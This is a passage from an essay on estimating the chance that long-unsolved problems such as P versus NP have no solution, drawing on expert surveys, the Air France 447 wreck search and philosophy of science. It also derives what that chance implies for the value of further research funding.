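Most of the rise from 61% to 88% comes from the disappearance of "don't know", which 22% had answered in 2002. Among people who chose a side, opinion hardly changed. The three-outcome model predicts this stability when both searches fail and are equally hard, but almost any model would predict it over so short a time. At a constant rate of work, the 17 years between the first and third surveys would add only about 57% to the work of the previous 30 years, which is about a fifth of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale.

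The model also predicts a slow drift toward "never resolved". The share of respondents in Gasarch's surveys who said nobody would ever settle the question was 5% in 2002, 3% in 2012 and 9% in 2019. The change is small, the respondents weren't the same people each time, and Gasarch switched to an online form in 2019, which probably discouraged unusual answers. In the 2019 survey, 99% of the respondents whom Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others.

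Believing an answer is different from expecting to see it proved, as a question Gasarch asked in 2019 shows. He asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that someone had settled the problem, but not which way. Of 89 people, 17 switched to P = NP.

Switching can be reasonable. Suppose someone is 90% confident that P ≠ NP but thinks a proof is very far off, while a fast algorithm, if one exists, could be found any day. She should guess that the news is P = NP if she thinks the chance of finding an algorithm tomorrow, if one exists, is more than nine times the chance of finding a proof of P ≠ NP, if one exists. Gasarch said he would switch. Several of those who didn't switch pointed out that the three theorists themselves believed P ≠ NP, so the answers don't cleanly measure how hard people think each proof would be.

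### Williams's 80%

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 80% in a chapter of Steffen and Woeginger's *Computing and Software Science* (2019). Many of his colleagues are nearly certain that P ≠ NP. Williams later told the podcaster Ryan Peterman that he had started at about 75% and raised it after his college classmate Scott Aaronson objected.

His chapter covers several claims about what computers can't do quickly. In the selection below, each claim implies the one above it.

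| Claim | Meaning | Williams's probability |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ PSPACE | Some problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in polynomial time | 90% |
| P ≠ NP | SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm | 80% |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Even when each clause has only three variables, the time for SAT grows exponentially | 70% |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | As clauses get longer, no algorithm keeps a fixed advantage over trying every possibility | 25% |

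So for SAT alone, the same expert, looking at the same failed searches, puts the probability of impossibility from 25% to 80%, depending on the kind of algorithm the claim rules out.

Williams thinks researchers rely too much on the natural rule of thumb that if many smart people have failed to do something, it probably can't be done. He thinks the people alive today have explored too few of the possible algorithms for their failure to be strong evidence of impossibility. He adds that theorists have been wrong more often about what is impossible than about what is possible. For decades they conjectured that a well-known family of matrices had a property called rigidity, but the conjecture turned out to be false.

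Williams himself gives a reason to treat that record as weaker evidence than it seems. Theorists rarely claim that a good algorithm exists until they know one, so most of the conjectures that can fail are claims of impossibility. The higher number of failures among these claims doesn't show that any particular one is likely to be false.

Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, thought Williams's 20% for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". Williams's figures were circulating before the book came out, and Fortnow responded to them in *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He was also responding to a post by Emanuele Viola, who believes that P = NP. Fortnow objected that such arguments rely on the few surprises and leave out the many theorems that turned out as expected. He added that the big surprises all came in the first two decades of work on the problem.

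Viola had also pointed out that theorists find new algorithms more often than they prove limits on algorithms. Fortnow found this unsurprising, because one algorithm is enough to show that something is possible, but a proof of impossibility has to rule out infinitely many.

### How much should the failed search count?

Much of this dispute is about the values of two probabilities, S and R. S is the chance that the field would still have no fast algorithm even if one exists, and R is the chance that it would still have no proof of P ≠ NP even if P ≠ NP is true. The failure to find either an algorithm or a proof multiplies the odds on P ≠ NP by R/S.

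Fortnow's point about infinitely many algorithms is a reason to put R close to 1. Suppose R is 0.9 and someone starts from even odds. If researchers would have had an 80% chance of finding an algorithm by now, had one existed, then S is 0.2 and the probability of P ≠ NP rises to 82%. If they would have had only a 20% chance, it rises to 53%. The failed searches alone would raise it to 99% only if that person were more than 99% sure that researchers would have found an algorithm by now, had one existed.

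Other evidence also supports a high R. Theorists have proved that several of their standard methods can't settle P versus NP. Williams describes three of these results, known as *barriers*, each of which explains why a whole family of arguments is too weak. Since those methods couldn't have worked, their failure to produce a proof is little reason to doubt P ≠ NP. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), Fortnow wrote that the field doesn't have even a viable approach, and that he expects no proof in his lifetime from people or machines.

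A reader replied that ruling out infinitely many algorithms isn't always hard, since Turing did it for the halting problem with a simple proof. Another answered that Turing's task was easier because he had to show only that no program works at all. A proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every fast program while allowing for slow ones that work.

The value of S is harder to estimate. In *Turing Award Winner*, Avi Wigderson, who has won the highest prizes in both computing and mathematics, gave Ryan Peterman several reasons for believing P ≠ NP. One was that people in many fields, often with money at stake, have looked for fast ways to solve thousands of NP-complete problems for 50 years or more without success. A fast method for any one of these problems would have solved them all, so people were trying many different approaches to the same question. Yet Wigderson called the reasons "not that convincing"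 and said that someone could find an algorithm tomorrow with an entirely new idea.

A remark in Williams's chapter also suggests a higher S. If P = NP, then some problems solvable in exponential time have no small circuits. Nobody has proved that such problems exist. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore settle a second famous question, so it is less surprising that nobody has found one, even if one exists. For the same reason, the assumption that the two searches are equally hard is a little less strange than it first appears.

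A failed search counts as evidence in discrete mathematics for the same reason as it does with the desk, so it must favour P ≠ NP at least slightly, though the lack of a proof that P ≠ NP could cancel the effect. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson describes an exchange with the physicist Luboš Motl, who held that partial evidence can't exist in discrete mathematics. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues more broadly that throwing away all evidence short of proof would only slow the field down.

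Williams himself produced a newer surprise in 2025. Theorists had known since the 1970s that a computation taking t steps could run in about t/log t memory, and many thought this was close to the best possible. He showed that about √t is enough, though the memory-saving version takes exponentially longer to run. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the computer scientist Paul Beame called it "a pretty stunning result". This is evidence against the idea that major surprises ended decades ago. But the work also fits Fortnow's account, because it led to a second result that researchers had long expected but hadn't known how to prove.

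### When a better question replaces the old one

As computers spread in the 1960s, Turing's question of whether a machine can solve a problem at all became less useful. Machines could in principle compute almost everything people wanted, but people needed to know whether a machine could do it in a reasonable time. Computer scientists turned to this better question, although nothing was wrong with the old one, which Turing had already answered for the halting problem.

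People have been replacing P versus NP in similar ways. One option is to accept a nearly right answer. In a version of SAT where each constraint involves three variables, random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the constraints on average. Wigderson explained that guaranteeing even slightly more than that is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The relaxed question is therefore no easier than the original for this problem.

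Another option is to solve only the cases that come up in practice. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard when stated as a general problem of minimising energy, yet the AI system AlphaFold works well on proteins from living things. Wigderson thinks real proteins probably have extra structure that makes their folding easier to predict. Fortnow says that computing now delivers most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP without breaking encryption. But few theorists think these successes replace the original question. In Gasarch's 2019 survey, 106 of 112 people said P versus NP was still relevant despite the success of practical SAT programs.

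How to count a replaced question depends on why people replaced it. If they dropped it because it was defective, the outcome belongs in the third group. If they left a sound question for a more useful one, the old question is still open and its probabilities should stay where they were, like those of a patient who moves away before a study ends. But if people tend to leave the questions that look most hopeless, the ones still being studied will look more solvable than the questions the field began with.

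If a funder cares more about the purpose of a question than its wording, answering a replacement can be a success, but q must then be the chance that nothing will serve the purpose. In the example with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, q for the original wording is 30%. Suppose that a fifth of the impossible problems and half of the ill-posed ones have a solvable replacement that would serve the same purpose. The chance that nothing will serve the purpose is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 21%. After four failed steps on the original question, and before anyone has tried a replacement, it rises to 24%, while the chance that the original has no solution rises to 36%. It is inconsistent to use the 36% to argue for giving up and then count an answer to an easier question as a success, because the 36% applies only to the original question.

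## When is a record of failure weak evidence?

In the running example, 10,000 researcher-years of failed work raise the chance that the problem is unsolvable from 20% to 33%. This figure depends on the assumptions that researchers would have recognised a solution, that they kept trying new things, and that early work counts as much as recent work. The calculation also leaves out partial results and how people choose problems. Most of these simplifications make the failure look like stronger evidence than it is.

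If finding something would make a claim more probable, then looking and not finding it must make the claim at least slightly less probable, so the popular slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is literally false. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone would have found a fossil midway between two living species by now if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.01% chance if they don't. Finding such a fossil would multiply the odds on a shared ancestor by 100. Not finding one lowers those odds by only about 1%, because nobody was likely to find one either way. Failed research is similarly weak evidence that a problem has no solution whenever the problem would probably still look unsolved even if it had one.

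### Would anyone have recognised a solution?

Let d be the probability that researchers recognise a solution when their work produces one. As before, S is the chance that a solvable problem would still be unsolved, which is one half after 10,000 researcher-years. A solvable problem then has a recognised solution with probability d · (1 − S), so

P(unsolvable | no recognised solution) = q / (q + (1 − q) · (1 − d · (1 − S))).

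If researchers recognise only half of all solutions, the chance that the problem is unsolvable is 25% instead of 33%. There is also a 25% chance that someone has already solved it and nobody has noticed.

S can't fall below zero, so the chance of unsolvability can't exceed q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − d)), however long the work continues. With d at 0.5, that limit is one third. The limit applies to every prior over difficulty, including those under which failure sharply raises the chance of unsolvability. Under the constant hazard, 100,000 failed researcher-years raised that chance to 99.6%. If researchers would miss one solution in ten, the same amount of failed work raises it only to 71%.

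Mathematicians sometimes overlook published solutions. Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems listed 685 of 1,105 as open in October 2025. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In January 2026, an AI system solved several of these problems, but some already had solutions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), number 397 had appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one from an earlier version because the answer was already in the literature.

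These cases don't show how large d is. One AI project screened 700 supposedly open Erdős problems and reported results on 13. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that the 13 mix new solutions with old ones that the system merely located.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much a wrong value of d can mislead searchers. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out a sound signal under water. Two ships listened along the planned route for 31 days and heard nothing, and sonar searches that year and the next also failed. The French investigators then asked a team of search analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation. The team estimated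 that a ship passing within range of the wreck had a 77% chance of hearing at least one beacon. Each pass without a signal therefore cut the weight on any spot within range to 23% of its previous value, before rescaling.

Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011, after a week of searching, a new expedition found the wreck in one of that map's high-probability areas. The listening ships had already covered the spot thoroughly. Investigators recovered one beacon, which produced no signal even when connected to a fully charged battery. In *Discussion of “Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447”*, Welsh (2014) points out that the searchers would never have found the wreck if they had ruled the area out.

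Stone and colleagues later thought they should have estimated the wreck's position and the beacons' condition together. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that this would also have given them a probability that the beacons had failed. The same approach works for research when d is uncertain, and failure should make people doubt their methods of checking as well as whether the problem can be solved. Suppose a field is equally likely to recognise every solution or to miss every one, perhaps because it tests proposals in the wrong way. After 10,000 failed researcher-years, the chance that the problem is unsolvable is 25%, and the chance that the field can't recognise a solution has risen from 50% to 63%.

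### How much separate work was there?

A problem can stay open for decades because hardly anyone works on it. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests AI systems on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a large catalogue of number patterns. For 47% of the conjectures, the catalogue's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and most have probably received little attention. As *From Solvers to Research* puts it, "Problem obscurity is not difficulty". In the running example, a conjecture that has been open for fifty years but has received only ten researcher-years of work has a 22% chance of being unsolvable, the same as a newer conjecture that has received as much work.

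If a hundred teams try the same approach and fail, the last ninety-nine failures may add almost no evidence. The search for the two beacons on Flight 447 shows how much it matters whether failures are independent. Stone and colleagues gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash and the listening equipment at most a 90% chance of hearing a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, a ship in range had a 92% chance of hearing at least one, and silence would multiply the odds that the wreck lay elsewhere by about 13. If they always survived or failed together, the chance was 72%, and silence would multiply those odds by only about 3.6. Researchers who learned the same methods from the same teachers may also fail together.

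A simple correction is to count only the effort that covered new ground. If 10,000 researcher-years contain only 100 years' worth of separate work, the chance that the problem is unsolvable falls from 33% to 25%. But the overlap has to be enormous to matter that much. The chance is still 32% if half of the work was duplication, and 29% if nine tenths was. On a logarithmic scale, halving the effort is less than a third of a tenfold step.

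It is also easy to correct for duplicated effort twice. Someone who based the range of 1 to 100 million researcher-years on how long other problems took has already allowed for ordinary duplication, since people working on those problems duplicated each other's efforts too. She should discount only the overlap beyond the normal amount.

A whole search may have been useless for a reason that nobody can identify. Aircraft and ships looked for floating debris from Flight 447 for almost six days before they found any. Stone and colleagues thought such a delay very unlikely if the search had worked as they assumed, so they gave a 70% probability to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. The same allowance in the running example would put the chance of unsolvability at 23%. The allowance is reasonable but dangerous, because someone who wants to believe that a problem is solvable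 can explain away any record of failure by choosing the allowance after seeing that record.

### Which years of failure count?

Early work may have failed because the necessary concepts or instruments didn't exist yet. Medieval astronomers' failure to see Neptune, for example, isn't evidence about how hard it is to see with a telescope. Anyone assessing a record of failed research therefore has to judge when serious attempts became possible. Davidson, for instance, counted failures to build AGI from 1956.

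Suppose 200 people have worked on a problem for fifty years, a total of 10,000 researcher-years. If the necessary tools arrived 25 years ago, only the 5,000 researcher-years since then count as evidence, and the chance that the problem is unsolvable is 32%. The chance is 29% if the tools arrived five years ago (1,000 researcher-years) and 25% if they arrived six months ago (100 researcher-years).

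Restarting the count makes sense mainly when the tools came from elsewhere, such as faster computers or a theorem from another branch of mathematics. If researchers spent their early years building the tools themselves, that work was part of the effort the problem required, so D includes it. New tools may also make the problem easier, in which case the upper end of the range should come down too. If the tools arrived five years ago and shortened the range from eight tenfold steps to six, the 1,000 researcher-years since then have covered half of the new range. The chance that the problem is unsolvable is then 33% again.

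Someone who believes a problem has a solution can always say that the crucial tool is still missing. This might be true, but it makes every past failure irrelevant, and unless she says what the tool would be, she can dismiss every future failure for the same reason.

Doubts about recognition, overlap and tools can weaken the evidence from failure, but they can't turn it into evidence for a solution. In the running example, accepting all of them in full can only move the answer from 33% back towards the original 20%, a change of at most 13 percentage points. Partial results can move it further.

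### What would partial progress have to look like?

The threshold model treats a problem as wholly unsolved until effort reaches D, so a field that has proved nine lemmas out of ten looks the same as one that has proved none. This is sometimes fair, since the last lemma may contain nearly all the difficulty, but it ignores any evidence the first nine provide. Davidson's model of AGI has a similar limitation. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that his framework is unsuitable when people know what fraction of the progress they have made. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers had to reach several goals, either in any order or one after another. These versions lowered the chance of success in the first decades but gave similar forecasts for 2036, because they made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already reached.

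An intermediate result is evidence about whether a problem is solvable only if the result is more likely to appear when the problem is solvable than when it isn't. Suppose that after 10,000 researcher-years, a solvable but unsolved problem has a 60% chance of having produced a certain milestone, and an unsolvable one has a 30% chance. If the milestone has appeared, the odds of unsolvability fall from 1:2 to 1:4, which returns the chance to its starting value of 20% and offsets the effect of four tenfold increases in failed effort. If the milestone hasn't appeared, the chance rises from 33% to 47%.

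Many encouraging results fail this test. If a false conjecture holds for all small numbers, mathematicians can verify case after case and be no closer to a proof. A result is also easier to interpret if people agreed beforehand that it would be a milestone. After decades of work, researchers in any field can point to an achievement, and those who want to continue will describe it as a step towards the goal.

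A reduction, which shows that solving one problem would also solve another, is one of the more informative kinds of partial progress. If a proof of a famous conjecture would also prove a lesser-known one, then the lesser-known conjecture is at least as likely to be provable as the famous one. Someone who is 90% sure that the famous conjecture is provable should be at least 90% sure that the lesser-known one is too, however many attempts to prove it have failed. *OEIS Open* gives AI systems no credit for such reductions, though it acknowledges that mathematicians value them.

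### How did the problem come to anyone's attention?

Problems often become famous because they have resisted many attempts, and this makes it easy to count the same failure twice. Suppose 1,000 newly posed problems follow the running example, so that 200 are unsolvable and 800 are solvable. After 10,000 researcher-years on each, researchers have solved 400. Of the 600 still open, 200, or one third, are unsolvable. Someone who estimates q from these open problems will correctly arrive at 33%. If she then applies the formula to the same 10,000 researcher-years, she will get 50%, which is too high because her estimate already excluded the solved problems.

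Anyone who picks a problem from a list of open problems is certain to pick an open one, just as a net with wide holes catches only large fish, whatever else lives in the lake. The fact that the problem is open is therefore no further evidence about how it differs from the rest of the list. The full update applies only if q describes problems as they were when people first posed them.

A person's q is often a mixture of the two. Suppose she gets her 20% by thinking of well-known problems that had already gone unsolved through 1,000 researcher-years each. Then only the last of the four failed steps is new evidence, and it raises the chance of unsolvability to 24%.

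People also choose problems because they look hard, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with their 68 conjectures. If a problem never looked likely to take less than 1,000 researcher-years, the range of effort it might need starts there, and failure before that point is not evidence that it is unsolvable. In the running example, this again leaves one informative failed step and a 24% chance that the problem is unsolvable.

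### When nobody can find a rival theory

Philosophers of science have studied a similar inference in which scientists fail to find a rival to an existing theory. String theory, for instance, makes distinctive predictions that today's experiments can't come near to testing. Yet physicists can still argue for it on the ground that nobody has found another theory that meets the same requirements. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, built a probability model to see whether such a failure can support a theory. It has four variables:

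- T, whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations;
- F_A, the fact that scientists have looked hard for a rival and haven't found one;
- Y, the number of suitable rivals that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them;
- K (D in their notation), how difficult it is to find a rival, given scientists' abilities and resources.

They make five assumptions. First, once the number of rivals is known, failing to find one is no further evidence about whether the theory is adequate. Second, the number of rivals is independent of K. Third, failure becomes no more likely as the number of rivals grows, and no less likely as the difficulty grows. Fourth, having more rivals does not make the theory more likely to be adequate. Fifth, for at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes both failure and adequacy more likely.

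Under these assumptions, P(T | F_A) is greater than P(T), so failure to find a rival supports the theory. The proof compares every pair of possible numbers of rivals, i and k. Let y be the probability of each number, t the probability that the theory is adequate given that number, and f the probability of failing to find a rival. At each level of difficulty, each pair contributes

y_i · y_k · (t_i − t_k) · (f_i − f_k)

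to the total. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if i is larger, neither can be positive. No product is therefore negative, and the last assumption guarantees that at least one is positive. The result still holds if the number of rivals might be infinite, provided that this isn't certain.

One objection is that scientists may fail to find rivals to a theory because they are not clever enough. Dawid and colleagues accept that failure also supports this explanation, and may support it more strongly than it supports the theory. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or several, and has a 90% chance of being adequate if it has none and a 30% chance if it has several. Suppose also that any rivals are equally likely to be easy or hard to find, and that scientists would miss all existing rivals 20% of the time if they are easy to find and 90% of the time if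 they are hard. After scientists find none, the chance that the theory is adequate rises from 60% to 69%, while the chance that any rivals are hard to find rises from 50% to 61%.

The theorem guarantees that failing to find rivals raises the theory's probability, but not by how much. The size of the increase depends heavily on how capable scientists seemed beforehand of finding rivals. If there was only a 5% chance that rivals would be hard to find, failure raises the theory's probability to 79%. If there was a 95% chance, failure raises it only to 62%. In the mixture prior, "no rivals" corresponds to an unsolvable problem, and "rivals that are too hard to find" to a solution beyond the effort spent.

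Critics have questioned whether the support is ever large enough to matter. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argued that it is significant only if the prior for the number of rivals is implausibly tuned. Dawid replied that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s (2015) no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical tests. The dispute over priors matters more for research problems, because a failed search for a solution is direct evidence about whether one can be found.

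Dawid and colleagues suggest using a field's track record to estimate how many rivals a theory has. If scientists in the same research programme have repeatedly settled on theories that later passed new tests, there were probably few rival theories they could have chosen by mistake, and the next theory may also have few rivals. Dawid and colleagues describe this argument only informally. For an unsolved problem, the corresponding evidence would be how similar problems turned out after a comparable amount of work, including those that are still open.

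## What does the chance of unsolvability do to the value of more research?

A funder deciding whether to pay for another year of research needs to know the hazard, which is the chance that the next unit of effort brings a solution. Doubt about whether the problem has a solution lowers the hazard, but in most cases the amount of work already done lowers it far more.

### Deriving the hazard

Let L stand for ln(b/a), the length of the whole range on a logarithmic scale. Seen from the start, the chance that the difficulty lies just beyond effort z is (1 − q)/(z · L) per unit of effort. Someone who has already reached z without a solution must divide this by the chance of getting that far, which is q + (1 − q) · ln(b/z)/L. The result is

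h(z) = (1 − q) / (z · [q · L + (1 − q) · ln(b/z)]).

If q is zero, this becomes 1/(z · ln(b/z)), the Global Priorities Project post's formula for a problem that certainly has a solution. In the running example, q is 20%, the range is from 1 researcher-year to 100 million, and L is about 18.4.

| Effort spent without success (researcher-years) | Hazard per researcher-year | The same as odds of about | Chance that the next tenfold step succeeds |
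|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 1 in 23 | 10% |
| 100 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,800 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 138,000 | 17% |
| 1 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 9.2 million | 25% |
| 10 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 69 million | 33% |

The hazard is a rate at one moment. In the first row, another researcher-year doubles the total effort, and the hazard falls during that year, so the chance of success over the year is only 3.0%. In the lower rows, one year adds so little to the total that the hazard and the chance are nearly the same.

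As failed work accumulates, the next tenfold step becomes more promising, but the next researcher-year becomes less promising because each step takes ten times as much work as the one before. In the formula, failed work shrinks the term in square brackets, which raises the hazard, but it also increases z, which lowers the hazard. Over the whole range, the bracketed term shrinks to a fifth of its original size while z grows by a factor of 100 million, so the hazard falls by a factor of about 20 million.

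The expected benefit of one more researcher-year is the hazard multiplied by the value of a solution. After 10,000 failed researcher-years, the next one is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than about 138,000 researcher-years. Many problems could meet that standard. finm calls the appropriate attitude "moderate fatalism", meaning that contributors should expect not to make the difference, but the small chance that they will can still justify the work.

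### Why the hazard shouldn't rise at the end

If the problem is given no chance of being unsolvable (q = 0), the hazard falls until total effort reaches b/e, or about 37 million researcher-years (e is about 2.718), and then, strangely, rises. The chance that the next researcher-year succeeds rises from 1 in 37 million at that point to 1 in a million at 99 million. Someone who is certain that the problem will be solved by 100 million has to believe this, because at 99 million only a million researcher-years remain in which to solve it.

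Her optimism comes entirely from her choice of upper bound. For a colleague who ended the range at a billion, the chance at 99 million would be only 1 in 229 million.

A modest point mass removes the rise. The hazard falls wherever its denominator grows with z, and differentiating the denominator shows that it grows as long as

q · L + (1 − q) · ln(b/z) > 1 − q.

The left side is smallest at z = b, where the logarithm is zero. The hazard therefore falls over the entire range if q · L > 1 − q, that is, if q > 1/(1 + L). In the running example, this threshold is about 5%.

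Allowing for unsolvability also makes the choice of upper bound much less important. With q at 20%, the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds after 99 million have failed is 1 in 457 million if the range ends at 100 million, and 1 in 742 million if it ends at a billion. These estimates differ by a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of 230 when q is zero.

### How much does doubt cost?

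Doubt about whether a problem can be solved lowers the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds. The table shows this chance after 10,000 failed researcher-years, for four starting values of q.

| Chance of unsolvability before any work (q) | Chance of unsolvability now | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 67% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.4% |

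Compared with certainty that a solution exists, a 20% initial chance that no solution exists divides the value of the next doubling of research effort by 1.5, and a 50% chance divides it by three. Only very strong doubt has a large effect, with a 90% chance dividing the value by 19.

The amount of past work can matter much more than the chance that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose one problem certainly has a solution but has already received 10,000 researcher-years of work. A second problem started with a 50% chance of being unsolvable and has received only 100. If both have the same range of possible difficulties, the next researcher-year is 29 times as likely to solve the second problem. The two would be equally promising only if the second problem had started with a 98% chance of being unsolvable.

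A funder choosing between problems of similar importance should therefore usually look first at how much work each has had, and then at whether it might be impossible. This assumes that researchers had no good reason to avoid the less-studied problems.

### Is it enough to multiply by today's probability?

Cotton-Barratt's advice was to estimate p, today's probability that the problem has a solution, multiply the value of the work by it, and hardly worry about how p will change. For the next researcher-year, the multiplication is exactly right. The hazard formula can also be written as

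h(z) = p / (z · ln(b/z)),

where p is the probability of solvability after all the failures so far. At 10,000 researcher-years, p is two thirds, and two thirds of 1 in 92,000 is 1 in 138,000.

His view that updating hardly matters is also nearly right in an old field with a wide range of possible difficulties. If 200 people add another decade of failure to those 10,000 researcher-years, p falls from 66.7% to 66.2%. A funder who kept using the old p would overstate the hazard by less than 1%. If she also forgot to add the extra 2,000 researcher-years to z, she would overstate the hazard by about 18%.

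But p can fall quickly with failed effort if people expect a solvable problem to be solved soon. A reader of the Global Priorities Project post imagined an engineer competing for a prize to design a bridge. She starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that any design can meet the conditions, and expects to lower this to under 10% if she works for a certain time without success. A fall to 10% would mean that she gave herself a two-thirds chance of finding a design in that time if one existed. By the end of that time, 25% would be much too high an estimate.

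The multiplication can also fail for a longer plan, because it applies to the benefits but not to the effort spent. Suppose a solution is worth 400,000 researcher-years, and a funder plans to raise total effort from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years, stopping early only if someone finds a solution. If the problem were certain to be solvable, the plan would have a 25% chance of success, so its average benefit would be 100,000 researcher-years. It would use about 75,000 on average, since success would sometimes come early, leaving a net gain of about 25,000.

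A one-in-three chance that the problem is unsolvable turns this gain into an expected loss of about 13,000 researcher-years. The expected benefit falls by a third, to 67,000, and the average effort rises to about 80,000, because an unsolvable problem always uses up the full 90,000. Multiplying the gain by two thirds leaves out this extra effort and wrongly gives a gain of about 17,000. The loss depends on the funder's commitment to the whole plan, so being able to stop partway is valuable.

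The same asymmetry appears in Wu's model, where a solver must spend resources on each new approach before knowing whether it is any good. As failures accumulate, the solver becomes more pessimistic about the problem. Wu finds that the solver then puts more effort into existing approaches before starting another, and sometimes returns to ones abandoned earlier. A solver who knew how difficult the problem was would never return to an abandoned approach. Growing doubt can therefore change which research is worth doing as well as how much.

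Multiplying the average value of a solution by the average chance of finding one also gives the wrong answer if the most valuable version of a problem is the one least likely to have a solution. finm imagines a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has a chance below 0.1% of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, so multiplying them suggests that the hour is worth $250. It is worth less than $1. Someone valuing a research problem should therefore estimate a separate chance of solvability for each version of the problem.

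### Do real fields have logarithmic returns?

The hazard's fall as 1/z comes from a prior for a single problem. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields should behave similarly. He assumes that a field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about the same number of problems, with about the same total value, but takes ten times the resources of the previous range to solve. If a field's resources grow exponentially, its results should grow linearly.

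The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978 from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that new drug approvals in the United States also grew roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially, though he notes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain this. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew logarithmically with total effort in mature fields but faster, with the square root of total effort, in new ones. That number may be a poor measure of progress.

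Newer evidence for the law comes from Kang and colleagues, who reported that knowledge grew linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially. They measured knowledge by the structure of the citations between 213 million publications. By this measure, 9% of the publications accounted for 91% of the knowledge. The index is new and, they acknowledge, not yet widely accepted. As a check, they looked at 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long proofs took. Because the list includes only proved conjectures, it can't show how unsolvable problems affect returns.

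The conjectures that Hisano and Sornette collected fit the law less well. The cumulative number solved grew by about 3.5% a year between 1850 and 2000, while the law predicts linear growth. One likely reason is that mathematicians posed new conjectures at a growing rate, so the stock of problems was never fixed. The list is also incomplete, so its growth rate is a weak test of the law.

In the tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, the cost per newly solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 in GPT-6 Astra's first run to about $67,000 afterwards. That fits the law, but the figures are based on only five solutions.

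Unsolvable problems lower a field's returns because they take up work that could have gone to solvable ones. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of work, each of the others is 5% harder than the one before, and every open problem gets the same amount of work. After 1,000 units, the field has solved 58 problems. If the field also contains 25 unsolvable problems that nobody can identify, the same amount of work solves only 49.

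The gap widens later. After 2,610 units, the original field has solved all 100 problems, while the mixed field has solved 75. Of the 50 problems still open in the mixed field, 25 are unsolvable, so half of its work at that point is wasted.

### Do most problems lie within a hundredfold range?

If returns are logarithmic, problems may differ less than people assume in how much they benefit from extra work. Thomas Kwa (2022) argues this in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, using a common method for choosing causes that multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little work it receives). Kwa defines tractability as the expected fraction of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it. For an all-or-nothing problem, this is the chance that the next doubling succeeds.

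Kwa's baseline is a 10% chance of solving a problem per doubling of resources. A problem ten times as tractable would be solved by a single doubling, which he thinks is rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved in theory would have a better chance than that with so large an increase. For example, he expects that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have much more than a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

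Kwa makes an exception for problems that may be unsolvable in theory, such as teleportation, which the laws of physics might forbid. He also excludes problems that nobody has a plan for attacking and those whose returns are far from logarithmic.

The mixture prior shows how strong the doubt must be before the first exception applies. If a problem is certainly solvable, the chance that the next doubling succeeds is about 30% divided by the number of tenfold steps left in the range. That chance is 7.5% with four steps left, 3% with ten, and 1% only with thirty. Cotton-Barratt similarly notes that the range enters his own formula through a logarithm, so it can hardly change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so.

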